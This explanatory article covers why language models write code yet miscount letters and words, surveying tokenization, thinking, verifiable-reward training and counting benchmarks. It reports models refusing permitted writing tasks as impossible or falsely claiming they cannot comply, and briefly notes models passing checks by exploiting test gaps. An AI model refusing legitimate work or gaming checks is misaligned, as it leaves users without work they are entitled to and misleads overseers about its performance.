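# Why language models can write programs yet miscount words: uneven abilities, their explanations and what they predict

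## How language models read and write text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, an instruction or half a document, it produces the words that come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They write working software and solve advanced mathematics problems, but they have also miscounted the letters in a short word and missed the target when asked for exactly 200 words. Researchers call these uneven abilities "jagged" because the models' strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. Much of the argument over the causes depends on how the models read and produce text.

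### Tokens

A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers, not as letters or words. A separate program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token, so a 200-word passage is roughly 270 tokens.

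Many tokenizers build their list of tokens through byte pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the pairs that most often occur side by side in a large sample of text. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, ran an English dictionary through the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which has a list of about 100,000 tokens. Only 6,015 of the words became a single token, while 37,012 became two and 26,283 became three. Spaces and capitals also affect which token a word becomes. For example, "world" with a space before it is number 1917, while a capitalised "World" at the start of a sentence is number 10343. The model has to learn in training that both tokens stand for the same word, because the numbers themselves don't indicate it.

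OpenAI's guide to its tokenizer, *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), includes the sentence "tiktoken is great!" With GPT-4o's encoding, this short sentence shows how much the different counts can differ.

| Part of the sentence | Letters | Tokens | Numbers the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiktoken | 8 | "t", "ikt", "oken" | 83, 8251, 2488 |
| is | 2 | " is" | 382 |
| great | 5 | " great" | 2212 |
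| ! | none | "!" | 0 |
| Whole sentence (3 words) | 15 | 6 tokens | 6 numbers |

The rule of thumb would have given four tokens for three words. None of the splits falls between "tik" and "token", where a person would notice a boundary. The encoding for GPT-4 does split there, giving "t", "ik", "token". The letter k occurs twice in "tiktoken", once inside token 8251 and once inside token 2488, but nothing in those numbers indicates a k. A model can count the k's correctly only if it has somehow learned the spelling of each token in training. Whether this is why models miscount letters is disputed. Words are easier to identify from tokens than letters are, because the tokenizer usually attaches a space to the start of the word that follows, so a token with a leading space is a fair sign of a new word.

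### One token at a time

The model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights) arranged in layers. Each incoming token becomes a list of numbers, which passes through the layers in order. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and further arithmetic transforms the result. The last layer's output is used to calculate a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, gives the example of an unfinished sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he... Here "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The network can write a correction later, but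 it cannot delete a token that has already been added.

A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work can go into any single token. Information moves up one layer at a time, so a network with L layers allows at most L steps in sequence before the next token appears (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Ceiling of a Task*). A longer text gives the network more to process in parallel but adds no further sequential steps. This limit matters most for problems where each step needs the result of the one before, such as working out where the cards end up after a long series of shuffles. Counting need not be a problem of that kind, because the mathematical circuits that He and colleagues use to model one pass through the network can tally many items in a single layer. Fixed depth alone therefore does not prove that a network must miscount, and one has to look at what trained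 networks do.

Some language models do keep track of character counts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text without writing out any working. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model must start a new line, whereas "tin" would fit. To decide correctly, the model needs a running character count, an estimate of the line width and the length of the next word. The researchers found all three inside the network. Different internal signals respond to different stretches of the line, one of them between about 35 and 55 characters and the next between about 45 and 65. When the researchers changed the count, the model's decision about the line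 break changed. The count is approximate, and the probes they trained to read it from an early layer were typically off by about five characters. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a similar count in Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from Meta, and reports that removing it sharply increased line-breaking errors.

### Thinking and tool use

Many current models write text for themselves before they answer. This text is called thinking, reasoning or chain of thought, and it is often hidden from the user. It helps because the network has a fixed number of layers. Each token of thinking sends the text through all the layers again, and later passes can read what the model has already written. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T steps of written working, a network of constant depth can solve any problem that a logic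 circuit of size T can solve.

On problems that must be solved step by step, written thinking helps a model because of its content, not just because it adds extra passes. He and colleagues prove that if filler replaces that content, accuracy falls to what a fixed number of passes could have achieved. Their experiments on competition mathematics agree with the proof. Erasing the thinking before the final answer lowered the accuracy of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the thinking did. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, takes nearly the opposite view, that extra tokens supply computing depth whatever they mean.

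The same seems to hold for counting. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven recent models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. When the models had to answer at once, they did about as well as chance in most conditions, and the last few letters had far too much influence on the answer. With thinking, every letter counted almost equally. In the transcripts the researchers inspected, the models went back over the letters and wrote down intermediate totals, and the amount of thinking grew with the number of letters. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) suggests that models take the final number from this kind of written working. Blocking the network's record of the original items at the moment of answering changed nothing, but blocking its record of the written working cut exact counts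 from 97% to 1% in a Qwen model and from 70% to 15% in a Gemma model.

Tool use goes further by handing part of the job to an ordinary program. The model writes a request in a format that the surrounding software recognises, the software runs the program, and the result is added to the text as more tokens. A model that can run code does not have to count 200 words itself, because it can write a one-line script that counts them reliably. Access to tools greatly changes what a test measures. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) compares two arrangements on sums of up to 30 operations. In one, the model may reason in writing but has to answer within a single reply. In the other, it works step by step with a calculator and an outside memory. A score from the second arrangement reflects the performance of the whole system, so *Six misconceptions about large language models*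 (2026) recommends that any description of a model's capabilities state the tools and the set-up.

### Two stages of training

A new network's weights are random and its output is gibberish. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it processes vast amounts of human writing (web pages, books, transcripts) and predicts the next token at each point. A separate program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. At this stage, a good prediction is one that matches what people wrote.

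The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model now writes whole answers, each answer receives a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. At first the scores came mainly from human preferences: workers compared several replies and chose the best, and developers trained a second model to imitate their choices. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a variant that replaces this second model with an automatic check. Training then maximises the average value of

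v(x, y) − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where x is the task, y is the model's answer and v is the score from the check. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against it. Without the second term, the model could drift into strange text that happens to pass.

The method works wherever a program can check whether an answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with tests, formal proofs, factual questions whose answers can be looked up in a database, and games. It also notes that a model may find answers that pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting gaps in the tests. A word count would be as easy to check as anything on the list. Developers may not reward every task that can be checked, however, and their choices are central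 to one explanation of uneven abilities, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

In a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy called training with verifiable rewards the major new training stage of 2025. Models trained this way learned to break problems into intermediate calculations without anyone showing them how. He attributed most of the year's progress to longer runs of this training on models of about the same size as before. According to Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025*, essentially every major developer released a thinking version of its model after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Test results from before 2025 therefore mostly come from models that answered straight away, and many are a poor guide to how a current model performs with its thinking switched on.

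### Three counting tasks

People often speak of "counting" as if it were one ability, but three different tasks go under that name.

Counting the words in a given text is the most straightforward case, because the whole text is already there, attention can reach every token, and the output is one number. The task gets harder as the text gets longer, and hyphens or stray punctuation can make it unclear what counts as a word.

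Language models have trouble counting the letters in a word because the letters are inside tokens. The word's length is rarely the problem, since the numbers involved are very small. A model that first spells the word out, one letter per token, then only has to count the items in a list.

Writing a text of exact length differs from counting the words in a finished one, because the model has to keep a running total while it composes and plan ahead so that the last sentence ends on the right word. If it has written 196 words out of 200 and the current sentence needs another nine to make sense, a correct total won't help. A plan without a count also fails. If the model plans four paragraphs of 50 words each but every paragraph runs three words over, the text ends at 212 words. Line-breaking also combines a count, a limit and planned words, but the count restarts at every new line, so errors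 have little time to build up. A person would write a draft, count it and trim it. A model can do the same if it thinks before answering, but not if it answers directly.

In *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025) considered how a person would write a 500-word story and identified four skills: recognising what counts as a word, counting, planning how many words each part should get, and fitting the prose to the plan. They measured each skill separately in models of the GPT-4o generation, which did not think at length before answering. Counting contributed most to the final error and planning least. The models' plans added up to nearly the right total, but the models had trouble carrying them out. Making the models count in their output at short intervals improved the count but damaged the writing, and texts tended to break off early.

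To address this, the researchers had outside software count the words. For a 200-word target, the software inserts a note of the current length after the 100th word, the 150th, the 175th and so on, at ever shorter intervals. On news summaries, this cut Llama-3.1-70B's average length deviation (the gap between requested and actual length, as a share of the request) from 11.1% to 3.2%. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) gets a similar benefit without outside software, by having the model print a countdown number before each word. Models can track length to some extent even without such help. In *LIFEBench* (2025), most models spaced their markers fairly evenly when told to place one every 100 words, although their accuracy fell as the texts grew longer.

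### The word "jagged"

The observation that machines and people find different things hard is older than language models. Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, remarked that computers could reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. In September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the image of a "jagged technological frontier" that runs between tasks of seemingly equal difficulty. They had run an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom had the help of GPT-4. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) recounts that the consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster on a product-innovation task, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. On a business case that looked no harder, 84.5% of those without AI reached the right answer, against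 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received brief training in how to use it. Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a post, *Jagged Intelligence*, on 25 July 2024, and one of his examples was that GPT-4o found two r's in "barrier", which has three. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied three minutes later with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that the word might have come from there. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, have since defined jaggedness explicitly against a human baseline, so that a model worse than people at everything by the same margin would count as perfectly smooth.

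## Recorded cases of strong programming beside failed counting

*Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026), published in the magazine The Argument in June 2026, asked how language models could solve historic mathematics problems and still miscount the letters in a word. It described rapid gains in scientific reasoning and in agentic coding, where a model writes, runs and corrects software largely by itself. Large companies had begun to rely on such models in areas like finance. The article also reported two recent mistakes. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, kept suggesting that "Google" contains the letter p, and ChatGPT had trouble counting the n's in the days of the week (there are three).

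Reports like these seldom specify which model answered, or whether it could reason before answering or run code. Controlled tests usually specify these conditions, which explain a good part of the recorded results.

### Writing to a requested length

*LIFEBench*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, tested 26 models on requests for texts of 16 to 8,192 words. Its 10,800 items combine 360 basic tasks with ten target lengths, each double the last, and three kinds of limit (exactly, at most, at least). The tasks are 120 questions to answer, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems, and 40 summaries of documents of 10,000 words or more. Half are in English and half in Chinese, where the target is a number of characters.

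The researchers computed two scores. The first is the length deviation, here with a sign that shows whether a text came out too long or too short:

LD = (produced − requested) / requested

Averages of this figure can mislead, because texts that are too long cancel out texts that are too short, and a few enormous texts can swamp the rest. The second measure, the length score, avoids both problems by turning each deviation into a number between 0 and 100. For requests of an exact length, it is

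100 · e^(5·LD) if the text is too short, and 100 · e^(−2·LD) if it is too long.

If the request is for 200 words, a text of 180 scores 61 and a text of 220 scores 82. Excess lowers the score less because a user can delete words more easily than add them. A score as low as 60 can therefore come from a text only a tenth too short. Neither measure is an exact-match rate.

When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini came first with 75.4, and its texts missed the target length by 13% on average. GPT-4o scored 49.1 and missed by 31%. When asked for "at most" a given length, 19 models scored above 90, but a very short text satisfies that request.

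Results got much worse as the requested length grew. Up to 128 words, o3-mini always scored above 80 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70. Between 256 and 2,048 words, o3-mini stayed above 70 while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 81 to 37. From 4,096 words upwards, no model consistently scored above 40. A 200-word passage is therefore in the range where the best models of early 2025 came fairly close to the target. Most models also did worse in Chinese than in English, and 19 of them did worst on summaries.

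Thinking before answering made less difference than one might expect in the five models tested in versions with and without it.

| Model | Length score, ordinary | Length score, thinking | Average deviation, ordinary | Average deviation, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 61.3 | 30% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4 | 44.0 | 36% | 53% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 48.7 | 50.6 | 23% | 29% |
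| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 57.8 | 19% | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.1 | 57.7 | 22% | 23% |

The score rose in four of the five pairs, but the average deviation grew in all five. Both can rise together because one text that is far too long adds a lot to the average deviation, while its score cannot fall below zero. The thinking versions may have come closer to the requested length on typical requests but missed it by more on some others.

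Factors other than miscounting also contributed to the poor results at great length. When the researchers asked for at least 32,768 words, or for as many as a model's output limit allowed, some models falsely responded that they could not comply. Only seven of the 26 models reached the target, even in the longest tenth of their outputs. Training for long writing also seems to matter. At 8,192 words, two models with such training scored 22 and 32 points higher than the models they were built from.

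A separate experiment tested counting directly by having the models end their text with its word count. Models that had overshot a short target reported too few words, and models that had fallen short of a long one reported too many. Both errors shift the count towards the number in the request, so the models may partly be repeating what the user asked for.

All of this describes models from early 2025. For current ones it is a starting point for comparison and no more.

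### Counting letters

Counting the r's in "strawberry" became the standard example in 2024, when most models miscounted letters about half the time, according to Yank-Jacobs. Few models that year could think before answering. By November 2025 the leading models answered the strawberry question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) collected screenshots of ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini getting close variants wrong. Gemini failed when the question added an extra r to "strawberry" and a distracting remark in brackets. The researchers picked these examples from a handful of attempts, so they show that the errors happened but give little indication of how often. The same paper presents evidence from January 2026 that developers had trained models on the strawberry question itself, which would make a correct answer nearly worthless as a test.

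Made-up words avoid that difficulty. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) is mostly about how AI shopping agents respond to persuasive web design, but its appendix includes a letter-counting test. The researchers asked six models five questions, 100 times each with thinking off and 100 times each with thinking on, for a total of 6,000 calls. Each prompt contained only the question, such as how many w's are in "waspbewwy", and the models had no tools. The researchers scored only the final answer.

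| Model | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on | Spelled the word out in the visible answer, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Turning thinking on raised overall accuracy from 80.3% to 99.3%. The starkest case is GPT-5.4 on "waspbewwy", which it got wrong all 100 times with thinking off and right all 100 times with it on. With thinking off, it was still right 95 times out of 100 on "raspberry", a real word whose letter count it may well have memorised. Every model correctly found no w's in "raspberry" on every try, so the mistake about the p's in "Google" is odd by the standard of these models.

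The last column shows why the Claude models did no worse when the researchers turned thinking off: they wrote their working into the answer instead, usually going through the word letter by letter. The OpenAI models replied in one short sentence. "Thinking off" is therefore a different condition for different companies' models, and comparisons between companies that rely on this setting partly measure how wordy the answers are.

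A model can spell a word out correctly and still miscount its letters. In a video posted on 13 September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly but insisted, despite repeated objections, that it contains three e's rather than four. The voice also said that it ran on GPT-6. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports that an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode still used an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model can pass a question to a more powerful one but had not done so in this conversation. The clip is therefore good evidence of what a user of the product may run into, but not of how well GPT-6 counts.

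In October 2026, *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight freely downloadable models with 2 to 32 billion weights on character-level tasks. It required each answer as a single value in a fixed format, which ruled out the workaround that the Claude models used. When asked for the length of an English word, without thinking or worked examples in the prompt, the models were right on 97.7% of words that form one token but only 46.2% of words that take six or more. With thinking, the figures were 100% and 75%. Words that take more tokens also tend to be longer, so these figures alone don't show whether the number of tokens or the number of letters makes the task hard. Accuracy also rose with size among the Qwen3.5 models. Given four worked examples and no thinking, those with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights got 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% of lengths right.

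Every model did poorly on one of the tasks, which was to extract the exact text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best score was 6.75%, from GPT-OSS-20B with thinking on and four examples. Thinking did not always help on other tasks. Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% on recognising palindromes without thinking and 88.6% with it.

### Avoiding a letter, and keeping many rules at once

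A rule such as "do not use the letter k" involves no counting, but a model can only keep it by knowing how a word is spelled before writing it. This is one of 36 kinds of rule tested in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026). Fifteen models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 rules at a time, and a program checked whether they followed each one. A typical prompt might ask for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter e, using no word longer than eight letters. The prompts did not suggest planning or reasoning step by step.

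When there was only one rule, the models included a required word 98% of the time, produced a table in the right format 94% of the time and always wrote the right number of sentences. They avoided a forbidden letter 47% of the time. Rules about the number of words were harder still. When asked to write a text that stated its own word count, the models got the count right 22% of the time. Counts had to match exactly, so 48 words failed a request for 50.

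Vasileva sorted all 5,267 failures to avoid a letter by type. In 4,022 cases, the real violations, the model tried to follow the rule but used the letter anyway. In 989 it refused the task, often calling it impossible, and used the forbidden letter in its explanation. In another 210 it broke the rule by restating it, and the remaining 46 came from confusion between capital and small letters. The mix differs widely between models. Refusals made up 443 of GPT-5.2's 493 failures, while all 511 of Llama 3.1 405B's failures were real violations. GPT-5.5 failed only 58 times, and 8 of those were violations. Counting refusals as spelling errors would make GPT-5.2 look about as bad at spelling as Llama, although it broke the rule a tenth as often.

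Of the real violations, 70.6% came in the first fifth of the text. Vasileva takes this as a sign that the model hits an unsuitable word almost at once rather than slowly losing track of the rule.

Adding more rules made each one a little less likely to hold. With k rules, the average share of rules that a model kept was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

which gives about 41% for eight rules. The chance of keeping all eight was far lower, 5.7%. Failures on different rules were nearly independent of each other, so the probabilities roughly multiply. A model that keeps any single rule nine times out of ten will keep seven together less than half the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, passed 98.4% of single-rule prompts and dropped below half at seven rules.

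Part of this decline came from the limit on output length. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, because its written reasoning had been using up the space. Telling models to plan first made no consistent difference. Letting them check and revise their text, or giving them five tries, helped them follow at most one or two more rules.

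### The car wash question

Another well-known failure, which doesn't involve counting letters or words, came from a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, lives 50 metres from the car wash, and asks whether to walk or drive there. The first post showed replies from four chat assistants, and all four advised walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

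The most careful test is in *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared the probabilities that seven downloadable models assigned to "walk" and "drive" as an immediate answer, without reasoning first. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven gave "walk" the higher probability on all six phrasings of the question. The study also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. In every model, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way on both trips. The need to bring the car shifted the answer towards driving by a roughly constant amount, but never determined it. The six failing models switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, followed the same pattern, and got the car wash right because its preference for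 walking was weak to begin with, even for coffee 10 metres away.

A model can therefore answer correctly just because it tends to favour driving. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit reverses the sensible answer, for instance by replacing a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. They tested ten models in the versions available in July 2026, with default thinking settings. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a hidden requirement, but in 18% of trials it acted as if there were one when the edit had removed it. The human raters did this about 10% of the time.

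Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, ran a larger but less controlled test. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* used the viral question with the 50-metre distance, each provider's default settings and a forced choice between driving and walking. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models correctly said to drive. Over ten tries, five models said to drive every time, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, while 33 never did. GPT-5 said to drive seven times out of ten. Perplexity's Sonar model answered correctly on its single try, but argued that walking pollutes more than driving because producing food for walkers takes energy. Over the next ten tries it gave the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk.

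Opper also had a survey firm put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said to drive. Some critics say the question is unclear, and the 28.5% who said to walk are some evidence for this. A hurried reader may think it asks whether such a short trip is worth the petrol. One early wording was ambiguous. According to *The Car Wash Test*, an essay on the episode, it gave the distance to the car wash but didn't mention wanting to wash a car. But the viral version states the goal, and people choosing between two buttons with nothing at stake will make some careless mistakes. The models' explanations also don't suggest that they read the question differently. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that an automatic wash would require driving the car in, but still recommended walking.

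The paired questions are better evidence against the objection, because Li and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of five raters agreed on the answer, which removes most of the ambiguity. The models still chose correctly only 73% of the time on questions like the car wash one, where an object had to be present at the destination, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of hidden requirement.

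Changing the prompt can remove the error or bring it back. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with the distance set to 100 metres, and got no correct answers. Telling the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised accuracy to 85%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the experiment on the newer Sonnet 4.6. With the same instruction alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials, but accuracy was between 0% and 30% when the instruction was part of a longer prompt of the kind that businesses use.

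IBM scientist Chris Hay says in *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* that the models that fail are typically small or have thinking switched off. Opper's results only partly support this. Grok 4.1 scored 0 out of 10 and its reasoning version scored 8, but Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 2. Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky adds that models have since learned this example, so success on the original wording no longer means much.

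Models still fail on new questions of a similar kind. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that rest on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with distracting numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, pointing out the problem and declining to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. The researchers selected requests that had made a model fail, so these figures don't measure how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use.

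### What is left with thinking switched on

Models now miscount the letters in a short word mostly when they answer without thinking first. With thinking on, GPT-5.4 made no mistakes in 500 tries, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini made 20, nearly all of them on "waspbewwy". The error can still occur in products built for speed, as in the voice-mode case.

Models still fail at longer and more exacting tasks when they think before answering. Thinking barely helped the downloadable models find a passage by character position, and GPT-5.5 still breaks some rule when it has to follow seven. None of these tests let the models run code. Code could count the words and cut text by position, but a model would still have to revise a 200-word draft until its length was right.

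Car wash mistakes are different, because there is nothing for a program to compute. They also persist with thinking at its default setting. Li and colleagues tried adding "think step by step" to the prompt in four models, and it made almost no difference. One of their questions was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on the car. On average, the ten models gave the correct answer, to drive, 46% of the time.

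## The view that text encoding and missing working space cause the failures

A popular explanation for miscounting is that a language model receives tokens instead of letters and, when it has to answer immediately, has nowhere to keep a count. A person asked to give a speech of exactly 200 words, without notes or counting on their fingers, would probably miss the target too, but nobody would conclude that they cannot count. By the same reasoning, a wrong letter count is poor evidence about a model's competence, and it is not odd that a model can miscount letters yet write a program that counts them.

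The explanation combines a claim about encoding with a claim about working space. Either could be true without the other, and the evidence for the claim about working space is much stronger.

### How tokens hide letters

GPT-4o receives "tiktoken" as three tokens, "t", "ikt" and "oken". To count the k's, the model has to recall how many each token contains and add them up. If it has to answer straight away, it must do both in one pass through its layers.

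*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) writes the task as a sum:

count of a letter in the text = its count in token 1 + its count in token 2 + … + its count in token n

For the k's in "tiktoken" this gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Since the vocabulary is finite, a network could in principle store the letter counts of every token in a table and add them up. Vocabularies typically hold 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). A table covering 26 letters for 200,000 tokens would have about 5 million entries, far fewer than the billions of weights in a current model. So an exact count is not impossible, even though tokens hide the letters.

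Models learn much of this table from ordinary text. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained simple classifiers to read letter counts from the internal signals of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. These classifiers did far better than ones trained on shuffled labels. The letter-count information rose sharply within the first two or three layers, and it was more complete for ordinary words than for random strings of letters.

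Word counts suffer much less from this problem, because a model can ignore spelling and count the tokens that begin with a space. In "tiktoken is great!", those are " is" and " great", and adding the first word gives three. This method misses words that follow a line break or an opening bracket, since they have no leading space. Encoding is still a weak explanation for missing a 200-word target in English. If this view explains such misses, the cause must be the lack of working space.

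### Counting down in the text

The best evidence that working space matters comes from a prompt that Juncheng Xie and Hung-yi Lee published in August 2025, in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*. It makes the model print a numbered marker before every word and stop at zero. For a five-word text, the output looks like this:

`<5>Hello, <4>world! <3>How's <2>everything? <1>Great. <0>`

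Software then removes the countdown markers. A 200-word text needs 201 of them, but each step is easy because the model only has to read the last marker, subtract one and write another word. The tokenizer stays the same. The markers also settle what counts as a word, but they mainly keep the running count in the text, where the model can read it.

Xie and Lee asked for coherent passages of 1 to 1,000 words on any topic, and for Chinese passages of 1 to 1,000 characters. The table gives the exact-match rate (the share of outputs with exactly the requested length) for four models without thinking.

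| Model | English, ordinary request | English, countdown | Chinese, ordinary request | Chinese, countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% | 1.8% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% | 0.5% | 78.0% |

In English, GPT-4.1's average miss fell from 129 words to 2 once it had somewhere to keep count. It went from almost never hitting the target to hitting it nearly every time, as this view predicts.

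The Chinese results suggest that encoding also matters. A Chinese token often covers several characters, so a countdown by character has to count within tokens, while a countdown by English word does not. Three of the four models did much worse in Chinese, and DeepSeek-V3 gained almost nothing. But Qwen3-8B did slightly better in Chinese, so encoding alone cannot explain the difference between the languages.

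The gain was smaller in harder conditions. On LIFEBench's exact-length requests, some of them for far longer texts, GPT-4.1's exact-match rate rose from 4.5% to 39.1%. Across all the models, most remaining misses on that benchmark were one word or character short because the model had run a marker together with its word. On MT-Bench-LI, a set of varied instructions, the paper's text gives GPT-4.1 an exact-match rate of 96.3% with the countdown, but its tables give 74.9%. The quality of the answers, as scored by a judging model, fell from 4.84 to 4.06. When GPT-4.1 wrote a free draft first and then rewrote it with the countdown, the quality score rose to 5.33, with an exact-match rate of 66.9%.

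Models that think before answering already have space to count, so they should need the countdown markers less. Given an ordinary request for English text, o4-mini hit the exact length 41.6% of the time, far more often than GPT-4.1. But DeepSeek-R1 did so only 14.1% of the time, and Qwen3-32B with thinking on 5.6%. Working space evidently helps only if the model uses it to count. With the countdown prompt, o4-mini hit the target more often (51.2%), but its average miss grew from 34 words to 347 because it sometimes refused or stopped after the first few markers.

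Xie and Lee also tested counting by itself, by showing eleven models a sentence and asking for its length. Accuracy was at least 95% for sentences of one or two words but below 20% for sentences of ten. However, the question asked for the number of "tokens" when the researchers wanted the number of words, so a model that took it literally could have given a different number and been right.

Tasks that depend on single characters also get easier when models have more room to work. Hou and colleagues gave models ten practical tasks of this kind, such as masking part of a phone number or reading a game board drawn in text. On boards of Gomoku, a game won by placing five stones in a row, o4-mini got 42% of the diagonal cases right at its low reasoning setting and 97% at its high one, using about six times as many tokens. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out the contents of each token character by character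 before answering. More thinking did not help every model. A small model trained to imitate R1's reasoning did worse than its ordinary counterpart on most of the tasks. Even models that reasoned before answering often failed to draw a table with straight columns, which requires the right number of spaces in every cell. GPT-5 succeeded 36% of the time, and no model succeeded more than 59% of the time.

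### Checking the text with code

A model needs even less working space if other software does the measuring. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system in which the model only writes and edits, while ordinary code checks the result. The system produces English reading passages at one of five levels of difficulty, which the code computes from four standard readability formulas. If a passage is too easy or too hard, the code prompts the model to replace words, restructure sentences or both. The code keeps an edit only if the text has moved closer to the target level and still contains most of the names, numbers and keywords from the source. The loop runs for at most five rounds.

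With a single prompt, the three models tested reached the requested reading difficulty in 21.1% to 31.6% of cases. With the loop, a partly different set of three models reached it in 92.5% to 98.8% of cases, in fewer than two rounds on average. These rates don't measure control of word count. The loop's rates are also partly circular, because it keeps editing until the text passes the same test used to judge success. The comparison is also imperfect because the single prompt produced new passages, while the loop adapted existing ones.

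Zhou and colleagues measured length only in the single-prompt experiment, where the targets were 300 and 600 words. The average length deviation was 7.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 8.1% for GPT-5 mini and 11.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, or 22 to 36 words for a 300-word passage. The software helped the models get this close. Because the easier passages had come out too short in pilot runs, it requested more words than the target, for instance 420 for a 300-word passage at the easiest level. It also requested another attempt if the text was more than 10% too short or 20% too long, and the models needed about two attempts on average. A word count could replace the readability score in the loop, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

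### Do models count better when they can see the letters?

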